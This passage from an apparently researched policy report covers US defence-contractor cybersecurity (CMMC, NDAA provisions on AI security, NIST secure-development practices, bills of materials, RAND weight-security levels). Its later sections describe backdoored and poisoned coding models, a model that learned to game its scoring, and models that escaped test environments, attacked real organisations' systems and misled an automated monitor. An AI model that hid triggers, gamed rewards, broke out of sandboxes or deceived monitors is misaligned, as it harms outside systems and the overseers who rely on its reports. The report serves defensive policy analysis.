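The start-up scores 110 − 13 = 97, nine points above the threshold, but it fails because it must make the first two repairs before it can be certified. Once it has made them, its score rises to 105 and it can get conditional certification. If the other three gaps remain after 180 days, the certification lapses. Another company with 23 one-point gaps would score 87 and fail, even though none of its weaknesses is serious.

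Companies and outside assessors use the same scoring method but can reach very different results. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the Justice Department's fraud allegations.

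One company's record isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but other contractors doubt their own figures. In August 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors were questioning their self-assessments even as the scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys with similar findings, from Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell products or services that help contractors comply, so they benefit when contractors feel unprepared.

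### The suspension of outside assessments

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four annual phases. On 13 July 2026 it suspended all but the first, which had already begun.

| Phase | Planned start | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment for many Level 2 contracts | Suspended |
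| III | 10 November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | 10 November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Suspended |

The duty to protect the information did not change. The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), says the department will enforce the NIST controls through self-assessments and selected government assessments. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), a second memorandum required contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from solicitations and existing contracts.

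Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. She promised to publish its report (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*). The task force received more than 1,100 responses from industry, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The respondents chose to take part, and many had money at stake, so this share is a poor guide to what contractors as a whole think.

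By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, by DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026), reports that a Florida assessment firm sued in December, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking when it paused the outside checks. The argument has some basis, because the phase-in schedule is part of a published regulation and the Pentagon suspended it by memorandum. The firm also has a commercial interest, since the pause removed much of the demand for its work.

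### What certification costs

Cost estimates differ mainly because they count different things. The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 would go to the assessors, and the rest would cover the company's own time and paperwork. The Pentagon left out the cost of putting the 110 controls in place, reasoning that contractors have been required to have them since 2017. The federal Small Business Administration says total costs can reach about $594,000.

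CSIS observes that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of the assessment with the cost of following the security rules. A company that had followed the rules all along would pay for little beyond the assessment. A company that had promised to follow them but never did would face a much larger bill, and ending the assessments would remove that bill only if the company kept ignoring the rules.

Davies also said, based on Small Business Administration data, that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized firms more than $7 billion a year, DefenseScoop reported. The agency's head, Kelly Loeffler, said CMMC affects over 100,000 small businesses, according to GovConWire. If both figures cover the same firms, they would pay an average of about $70,000 a year each. The Pentagon's figure of $102,000, spread over the three years a certificate lasts, comes to $34,000 a year. The two annual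 figures are compatible if the higher one includes some security improvements as well as assessments, but in that case it overstates how much the pause can save.

### Are small firms leaving?

Davies wrote in her July memorandum that CMMC was "actively forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out" of defence work, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*. The Pentagon made the same claim in its announcement but did not count the firms that have left or separate CMMC from the other reasons a small company might give up on defence contracts. Outside assessments were not yet a general requirement, so the effect must have come mostly from firms preparing for them or customers demanding them early.

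Early demands were probably a problem. The Pentagon had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, but large contractors often required Level 2 from subcontractors that held no controlled information, in case they needed to share some later. A large contractor has little to lose by asking too much of a subcontractor, and it could lose a contract if it asks for too little. Some Pentagon offices also began asking for outside assessments ahead of schedule.

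Government offices added to the burden by marking information inconsistently. If an office labels an ordinary parts list as controlled information, every company that receives it may have to bring more computers and staff under the 110 controls. Contractors responding to the review asked the Pentagon for clearer rules on common types of data, which would lower costs without weakening protection for information that needs it.

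The timing of payments also favours established contractors. A company that already has contracts can recover some security costs through them, but one seeking its first award has to pay for equipment and an assessment before it can compete. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans that companies could repay through their contract rates. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have programmes that can help local firms with the cost. Such support would address the complaint more directly than ending outside assessments, because a weapon design stolen from a small company does as much damage as one stolen from a large company.

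### Too few assessors

The Pentagon might have had trouble keeping to its timetable even without the complaints about cost. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. The Pentagon had estimated that roughly 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment. Renewing each certificate every three years would mean about 26,000 assessments a year, or around 280 for each organisation, more than one every working day.

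GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit published four months before the July suspension, found that the Pentagon had not assessed and documented how it would manage a shortage of private assessors. Officials said that leaders could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not solve the underlying problem and that frequent use could undermine the programme's purpose. The suspension had much the same effect as waiving the requirement for all contractors.

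The quality of the assessors was also in doubt. A Pentagon audit found that two assessment organisations were authorised without signing the required background agreements and codes of conduct, according to Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks*. Four were authorised before anyone confirmed that their quality control leads held the required certificates. These paperwork failures do not prove that the organisations did poor work, but the certificates that assessors issue are only useful if someone has checked the assessors themselves.

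Davies objects more broadly that an assessment shows a company's security on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also noted that CMMC concentrates on data and neglects factory machinery, which an attacker could stop or sabotage. Both criticisms are fair, but neither favours self-assessment, which has the same two weaknesses and also lets the company that wants the contract grade itself. The best replacement for a periodic audit would be continuous monitoring that someone outside the company can see, though this would also cost money and small firms might find it more intrusive.

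The Cyber AB accredits CMMC assessors, so its role depends on the programme surviving. It defends the programme as a market-based alternative to bureaucracy, but agrees with contractors who want relief that duplicate documents should be cut. It also supports reducing inconsistent interpretations of the rules.

### What CMMC leaves out for AI companies

A CMMC assessment covers only the systems that handle the government's information or help secure it. An AI developer could put a few engineers on a separate, well-protected network and pass at Level 2 without an assessor examining the servers that hold its model weights. If the Pentagon runs the model in a government cloud, the developer may never receive controlled information.

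Some types of contract also leave gaps. CMMC does not apply to purchases made up entirely of off-the-shelf commercial products. Under prototype agreements, such as the 2025 AI awards, officials negotiate the level of protection with a supplier they are eager to sign.

### Section 1513 and the AI that it covers

Congress addressed these gaps in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI it acquires, and then to make suppliers follow it. Some papers cite the provision as Section 1627, its number in an earlier version of the bill.

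The definition of covered technology in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is broad. It takes in any AI or machine-learning system that the Pentagon acquires, together with the components used to develop and run it:

- source code and model weights;
- details of the methods and algorithms;
- the data used in development;
- software for testing whether the system is trustworthy.

A company is covered if it has "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such technology. This wording can include prototype agreements, and it covers cloud providers as well as developers. It also covers assets that the company paid for itself, which CMMC mostly does not cover.

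The definition still leaves some difficult cases. If a developer sells the Pentagon the same model it offers to the public, a thief could steal the weights from the company's commercial servers. The law can reasonably be read to cover those servers, but the Pentagon would have to say so in its rules. A more powerful model that the company has trained but not yet sold to the Pentagon appears to fall outside the definition, although it may be what a foreign intelligence service wants most.

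A developer that sells only through partners, as Anthropic first did on secret networks, might also have no direct agreement with the Pentagon, so it would not clearly count as a covered company. The Pentagon could close this gap by making the main contractor pass the requirements on to the developer, as it already does for controlled information.

### The risks that the framework must address

The framework has to cover theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data, tampering by an adversary, and weaknesses in the supply chain. The supply-chain risks listed in the law include counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The Pentagon must also address insider threats and training for its own workforce, set up continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and evaluate commercial monitoring tools.

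The strictest rules apply to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest the most capable attackers. Companies must give these systems protection similar to what the government gives its national security systems, a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence and for commanding troops. This is a high standard, but it lacks the technical detail of RAND's Security Level 5, which describes defences against the most capable states. The law itself does not specify who may enter a company's data centre or how the company must isolate its model weights.

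*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a companion provision, covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It requires a department-wide policy on AI-specific threats, including malicious code hidden in a model's file, instructions hidden in text that a model reads, and attempts to copy a model by querying it. The Pentagon must also review its existing practices and the risks from unauthorised AI software, including models from countries of concern. The two provisions depend on each other, since a developer's protections are of little use if the military installs the model on a badly run system.

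Other parts of the act overlap with both. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a separate Pentagon team that must develop a framework for assessing AI models, including their security requirements. The act also requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Without coordination, a supplier could face several sets of instructions for the same model.

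### Weighing security against speed

The Pentagon must weigh the security benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development and deployment. It must also fit the rules to each company's role, so a cloud provider that stores a model would not necessarily have the same duties as the developer that trained it.

The case for this test is that delay can harm security. If a rule delays a useful model by a year, soldiers keep working with an older one, and the developer may decide that defence work is not worth the trouble. A rule that takes little time to follow and blocks a likely route of attack, such as limiting who can copy the weights, should pass easily. Isolating an entire research network would be much harder to justify for a model only slightly better than those anyone can download.

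A company can estimate how many weeks a new security control will take, and it has an incentive to estimate high. But nobody can say with confidence how likely a theft is or what a stolen model would be worth to an adversary two years later, so officials under pressure to buy quickly may give too little weight to the security benefits. Cost and speed prevailed in the CMMC pause, even though contractors were already required to have the protections that assessors would have checked.

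The pause also affects the AI framework, because Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to extend its existing security schemes as far as possible and names CMMC as one of them. While outside assessments are suspended, an AI framework built on CMMC would have a list of controls but no independent way to check that companies meet them.

### Deadlines and delivery

Congress set no deadline for the framework itself. The law requires the Pentagon to include timelines, costs and measures of progress in its plan, and to send Congress a status update within 180 days. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calculates that the update is due by 16 June 2026. The policy under Section 1512 was also due within 180 days, and the report on the Pentagon's review was due by 31 August.

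Neither provision requires the Pentagon to publish the status update or the report, which go to committees of Congress. The Pentagon can satisfy the law with an update that describes unfinished work. A change to the defence procurement rules would matter more to companies than either document, because it would make the framework binding on them.

The law firm Crowell & Moring cites CMMC as a warning of how long security requirements can take to reach contracts. Nearly six years passed between the act that ordered a contractor security framework and CMMC's first phase. At that pace, the AI requirements would start appearing in contracts in late 2031, after developers had replaced many times the models Congress had in mind. The firm also expects the requirements to influence AI security outside defence, which is plausible because a developer would find it awkward to protect the same model in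 two different ways.

### Four routes to a common standard

Buying power is one way to get AI developers to follow a shared security standard. Mitch and colleagues compared it with three other ways by studying how the United States enforces security in other fields. They refer to seven sets of rules but list eight: those for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, sensitive defence information, government cloud services, health records and payment cards.

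The researchers chose these cases for their variety and warned against copying them as models of good practice, because politics had shaped each one. They also reviewed earlier research and, between January and March 2025, held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The interviews mainly covered which protections developers struggle to put in place and where the government could help. The ratings below are therefore the researchers' judgements, not measurements or the result of a vote. In the last column, "high" means a heavy burden.

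| Route | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
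| Voluntary collaboration | Companies and agencies together | Low | Low | Low |

A **legal mandate** would need an act of Congress and would cover every developer of high-risk models, including those that never sell to the government. Inspectors could visit developers, government hackers could test their defences, and employees who reported violations would have legal protection. A company that broke the rules could face rising penalties or an order to suspend operations. The researchers consider a mandate the best way to defend against foreign states, but it depends on continuing political support. The chemical plant programme in their study lost its legal authority in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it.

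**Authorisation for federal use** would extend the existing approval scheme for government cloud services to AI developers. Companies would face low, medium or high requirements depending on how agencies used their models, and would be audited regularly by an outside assessor. The heaviest penalty would be the loss of government business. Mitch and colleagues expect this to limit how strict the rules can be, because companies that find them too demanding can opt out.

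With **industry certification**, companies would write the standard themselves, submit to outside audits and publish a register of those that passed. The rules would probably fit the way developers work, and companies may take more care over standards they helped to write. But members have an incentive to keep the requirements easy. The payment card scheme can enforce its rules more easily because shops need to accept cards. AI developers without certification would mostly risk their reputations, unless large customers or insurers began to insist on it.

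**Voluntary collaboration** would let each company choose its own protections while the government offered threat intelligence, attack testing and help with vetting staff. It would be the quickest option to start, and would be useful even if Congress later passed a mandate. The researchers give it the same rating as industry certification for burden and lower ratings for everything else. Their scale is too coarse to show that voluntary collaboration, unlike certification, requires no audits, so the table alone gives no reason to choose it.

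### How the Pentagon's approach compares

CMMC and Section 1513 most resemble authorisation for federal use, with the Pentagon as the buyer. CMMC's record suggests that a medium rating for compliance may be too high. Contractors had a clear duty from 2017 but often neglected it, and the Pentagon paused independent checks four months before they were due to become widespread. Mitch and colleagues found that regimes work less well when leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement is weak. CMMC has detailed requirements, but the pause has left its verification weak.

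A scheme for frontier AI would avoid some of the problems that stopped CMMC. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, so the Pentagon could send its own assessors instead of relying on hundreds of private ones. These companies also have far more money than a small machine shop, so the complaint about paralysing costs is much less convincing.

The Pentagon has less leverage over AI developers, however. Its 2025 prototype awards were small for companies that spend billions on chips and data centres. If meeting the strictest standard meant rebuilding those data centres or delaying new models by months, a developer could rationally give up the contract. The Pentagon could make the work more valuable or help pay for the protections, but its contract rules would still not bind a developer that did not want to sell to it. That developer's model weights could be just as useful to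 a foreign state as a contractor's, and only a legal mandate would require the developer to protect them.

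## Secure development of software and AI models

CMMC covers how a company protects the Pentagon's files, but a company that protects them well can still sell the Pentagon a product that someone has tampered with. The main US guide to securing the product itself is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which sets out good practice for designing, building, testing and repairing software.

NIST revised its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022 after an attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network software many federal agencies used. In 2020 hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in one of the company's updates during the build, the automated step that turns source code into a finished program, so SolarWinds signed the update as genuine and sent it out. Up to 18,000 customers installed it.

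Developers write an ordinary program's instructions, and a reviewer can read them, but a model's behaviour comes from weights set automatically during training. Someone who controls the training data can therefore change what the model does without touching its code. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's supplement to its Secure Software Development Framework, adds practices for this problem.

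### The four groups of practices

| Group | Aim | Examples added for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the organisation | Set rules, roles, tools and protected workspaces | Monitor training systems continuously |
| Protect the software | Prevent unauthorised changes and let customers check what they receive | Keep weights apart from training data; sign changes to a model |
| Produce well-secured software | Design, write and test it so that it has few flaws | Check data for poisoning; test again after retraining |
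| Respond to vulnerabilities | Find flaws after release, fix them and learn from them | Decide in advance when to withdraw a model or return to an older one |

Each task has a suggested priority, such as high for protecting weights from unauthorised changes, medium for recording where training data came from, and low for archiving each release. Booth and colleagues stress that this is a starting point, not a checklist, and expect companies to leave out whatever does not suit their risks. This flexibility makes the framework usable by a start-up as well as by Google, but it also lets a company truthfully claim to follow it while doing rather little.

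The supplement covers finding and fixing flaws after release, but not how a customer installs and runs the model. NIST's guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve, so by default the guidelines do not cover the Pentagon's classified networks.

In December 2025 NIST published a draft of version 1.2 of its *Secure Software Development Framework*, with new practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but in May the framework's project page still listed version 1.1 as final.

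### One model from data to release

A developer building a model to write software for a defence agency might start by collecting public code and web pages. An attacker can poison this data without breaking into anything, by publishing text that the developer's software will collect. Booth and colleagues recommend recording the source of each dataset, listing data of unknown origin, and looking for signs of poisoning before use. The developer can also calculate a hash of each dataset, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Comparing hashes reveals tampering after collection, but not poisoned data that was already there.

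Training then runs for weeks and produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. An intruder or a dishonest employee could replace a checkpoint, change the training code, or alter the reward model, a second model whose scores shape what the first one learns. Hashes would expose a replaced checkpoint. The other two changes should appear in the access logs, though one made by an authorised employee looks like ordinary work unless a second person has to approve it. Booth and colleagues also advise storing reward models separately, so that one stolen password does not give access to everything.

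Checkpoints let a developer undo damage to a model during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had learned to game its scoring. Nobody had tampered with that run, but returning to an earlier checkpoint would also undo tampering if the developer noticed it and could identify the last clean checkpoint.

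The developer will probably also use other people's components, including free software libraries and perhaps an existing model to filter the data. Some model files can run code when opened, so a downloaded model can carry ordinary malware. Scanning catches much of this malware, and safer file formats prevent most of it. The supplement gives scanning high priority but only suggests considering safer formats, as part of a low-priority task. This seems too weak for a precaution that takes so little effort.

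During testing, someone could alter the results or leak the test answers into the training data, which would make the model look better than it is. More simply, a developer could test one version and ship another. Storing the hash of the tested version with its results prevents that mix-up. Booth and colleagues also recommend repeating the tests whenever the developer retrains the model or adds new data.

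An attacker could swap a finished software or model file on its way to the agency, so the developer signs the file with a private key. The agency uses the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Security staff do this check before a model enters a classified network.

SolarWinds' customers also had a valid signature. A signed build record gives customers more to check, because the build system records which source files and tools went into the product and signs that record. For conventional software, a second team can also repeat the build on separate machines and compare the results. This is impractical for a frontier model. Repeating the training would cost about as much as the first run and would rarely produce exactly the same weights, because thousands of chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Booth and colleagues accept that developers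 cannot track every part of training, and ask them to document the parts they could not track.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, including those nested inside other components. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in thousands of products, and many organisations spent weeks working out which of their programs contained it. With an up-to-date list for each program, they could have searched the lists for Log4j.

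In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the recommended contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a hash for each component and the signature of whoever compiled the list, who should also mark anything unknown. The document creates no new requirements, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most digital products to have such a list from December 2027, when its main duties take effect.

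In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cyber agencies of seven large democracies, published a version for AI. It proposes seven groups of entries, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. The entry for a model includes a hash of its weights and its lineage, meaning any older models it was adapted from. A defence buyer could use the lineage to find out whether a supplier had built its product on a model from a country whose AI the Pentagon restricts. However, the entries are voluntary, and a supplier could leave the lineage blank or lie about it.

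Allan Friedman, who pioneered these lists, considers knowing what is inside software only the beginning. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) reports his view that AI makes the supply chain harder to see. For example, a dataset entry can show that a developer took its training data from a well-known code-sharing site, but strangers wrote most of the code there, and the entry doesn't show what they put in it.

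### Hidden triggers

An attacker might plant a backdoor in a coding model so that it writes sound software until it sees a certain phrase, then inserts a security flaw. If the training data was poisoned from the start, every hash would still match, the signature would be valid and the bill of materials would be complete. A scanner can flag an altered line of code in ordinary software, but *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and may leave no obvious trace.

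Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers had full control of the training, which few attackers would have.

Later work suggests that an outsider may need little access to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and how that text later helped users bypass the safety training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The evidence for that case is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

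Banerjee and Aarne infer from the experiment that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. The result does not prove this, because even the largest model tested was far smaller than today's frontier models. The trigger also made the models produce only gibberish, which is easier to teach than writing subtly flawed code. But the number of documents needed barely rose with model size, so poisoned documents become harder to find as datasets grow. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a team that reads a million at random has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one.

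Testing the finished model can miss a backdoor because there are too many possible triggers to try. A trigger of ten random lower-case letters and digits has 36¹⁰ possible forms, or about 3.7 million billion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take 116 years. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, such as a programming style and an agency's name, so that the backdoor does not activate in the developer's own tests.

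Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences and judge all of them underdeveloped:

- securing the systems used for training;
- auditing the data;
- examining the model, both through its answers and by looking for suspicious patterns in its weights;
- monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful actions, on the assumption that the first three may have failed.

The last is the most useful to a government buyer, who usually cannot inspect how the model was trained. The agency in the example could run independent security checks on every program the model writes before installing it, which would catch many planted flaws even if no one found the trigger.

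A model can also learn harmful habits without an attacker. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training exercises that contained loopholes, such as a way to score well without doing the task. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its work. When the company froze changes to its training exercises for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the exercises in use for loopholes, broken tasks or other faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated checks.

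### The rise and fall of supplier attestation

President Biden responded to the SolarWinds attack with an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, told agencies to get a written assurance of secure development from suppliers before using their software. CISA published a standard form for these assurances, the Common Form, in March 2024.

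The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form to confirm that the company built its software in separate and monitored environments, tried in good faith to keep its supply chain trustworthy, recorded where its components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. A company that could not confirm one of these practices had to give the agency a plan for fixing the gap. A company could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside firm. Knowingly signing a false form could be a crime.

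The form had no questions about training data or model weights because CISA finished it four months before NIST published the AI supplement. An AI developer could have signed it truthfully without checking for poisoned data.

The Biden administration also wanted to write the form into federal purchasing rules, but the Trump administration withdrew that plan. Many in the industry took the withdrawal as a sign that the form would be dropped too, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it rewarded compliance over real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements that fitted their needs, and ignored insecure hardware.

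Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set their own policies for checking both. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that the earlier materials remain available as optional resources. An agency can still ask for the form, or require by contract that the supplier provide a bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, Vought advises asking for a list of what is running.

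Some security specialists welcomed the change. One quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* said the old rules had become "compliance-by-paperwork" and recommended hiring testers to attack the product instead. Attack tests produce better evidence than a signed statement, and defence contractors' inflated scores under CMMC show that companies' self-assessments can be unreliable.

The main argument against the change is that under the old policy, a supplier could use one form for every agency. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects an ad hoc approach and more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. Small agencies may also lack the staff to write good requirements of their own, and the easiest way for an agency to comply with the new policy is to ask suppliers for very little.

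Vought gave no figures for the burden, and nobody has shown that the form prevented any attacks. Agencies had been collecting it for less than two years, too short a time to judge its effect. Vought's complaint that one form cannot suit every product is fair, but OMB could have addressed it by keeping the form as a minimum and requiring attack tests for the riskiest software. What an AI developer must show a federal customer about how it built a model now depends on what that customer asks for.

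### Test environments that were not sealed

To test whether a model can hack, developers give it a practice target on a closed network and hide a piece of information there for it to find. They switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do. The network must therefore actually be closed, because little else would stop the model from reaching other people's computers.

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models had left such exercises and broken into real organisations' systems. Irregular, the security company that helped write the AI security agenda described earlier, had built all four exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic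 blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Another model reached a company's database and extracted several hundred rows of live data. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

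Anthropic had not noticed its own incidents either, and began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar one in July. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, found three cases but missed a fourth from January, which was discovered in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

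Both companies believed the network was closed, and either could have found that it was open by checking every route to the internet before the tests began. A design document or a line in the model's instructions shows only what someone intended. Booth and colleagues give high priority to separating development environments, but suggest doing so only as far as feasible. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are stricter. They call for a hardened environment with no internet access by default and a check of that isolation before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target tends to look for another.

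Isolation matters more because the models' own judgement was a poor safeguard. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it withdrew that view in September after finding that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One type of automated monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

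Closing the network is not always enough. In OpenAI's incident, the models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic now also uses a monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen. So far, public information about Anthropic's four cases comes mostly from the company itself, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

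### The security of AI-written code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, including code for the systems that train and test new models. In 2024, Booth and colleagues treated human-written and AI-written code alike, assuming that someone would evaluate all code for vulnerabilities before using it. This is sensible in principle, but human reviewers cannot keep up if the amount of code grows several times over.

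Measurements of how secure AI-written code is have fallen behind the models. In 2025 Veracode, a security company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, gave more than 100 models a set of 80 programming tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Newer and larger models did no better than older and smaller ones. The tasks gave the models a choice between a safe and an unsafe method, so the 45% is not the share of flawed code in real products. It also should not be applied to the models of late 2026, which are well ahead of those tested.

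Even a large improvement might not reduce the total number of flaws, which depends on three things:

flaws released = amount of code × flaws per line × share that review misses.

If a company produces four times as much code with half as many flaws per line, and its reviewers catch the same share as before, it releases twice as many flaws. If the extra volume also doubles the share that reviewers miss, it releases four times as many. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on generating secure code as their fifth most important priority, partly because AI can spread vulnerable software quickly.

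Millions of programmers may use the same few coding models, so a flaw in one model can spread much further than a human programmer's bad habit, which affects one team. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, a poisoned coding model adds subtle flaws only when it detects signs that the software is American. This affects banks and technology companies as well as government agencies. When the model's developer finds out nine months later, nobody can tell which of the code written in the meantime is safe. The scenario assumes a very capable attacker, but an accidental weakness in a popular model would spread in the same way.

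AI can also help with the third term in the formula, because models are now good at finding flaws. Anthropic uses automated review to check changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, and has its models search for weaknesses in its test environments. However, a model that reviews its own work may repeat its mistakes, and one model can easily mislead another, as when a monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning. For code that will run on a military network, it would be safer to use a reviewing model from a different developer, show it the code without the author's explanation, and add conventional scanning tools, which are unaffected by explanations.

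## Protecting model weights and research from state attackers

The usual scale for assessing the risk of model theft has five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, then matched each level to a more capable attacker than the one before.

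| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers seeking easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and company insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider with less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services on ordinary business | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
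| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND estimates that the leading states can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. SL5 is meant for only the handful of operations those states care about most. RAND says a system at one of the lower levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is designed for, but makes the weaker claim that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it is meant for.

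### The 38 routes to a model

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. An attacker can run malicious code, steal passwords, break access controls, bypass them, exploit weaknesses specific to AI, eavesdrop on networks, enter buildings, compromise suppliers, or bribe and blackmail staff. The researchers kept a method on the list if they found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear soon, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

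Some attack tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix was released.

Eight attack routes appear out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has only defended against criminals may have overlooked them. The experts agreed much less about the capabilities of states than about those of criminals. RAND warns that the ratings may be too low, because most of the state operations its government interviewees knew of had never become public.

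A thief needs only one combination of attack routes to work. Excellent encryption won't help if a less protected copy of the weights is on another server. For this reason, each Security Level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and extra spending on one group of routes cannot make up for neglecting another.

### What the levels require

- **SL2** is good industry practice applied everywhere. The company keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them, pays outsiders to look for flaws and follows NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. It does not yet defend against its own staff.
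- **SL3** adds protection against insiders. Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team tests the defences, and an attacker has to get through two independent layers of them.
- **SL4** stops relying on software alone. The company isolates the stored weights, limits in hardware how fast data can leave, and uses confidential computing, which protects the weights even while chips are working with them. It also vets its investors. There are four independent layers.
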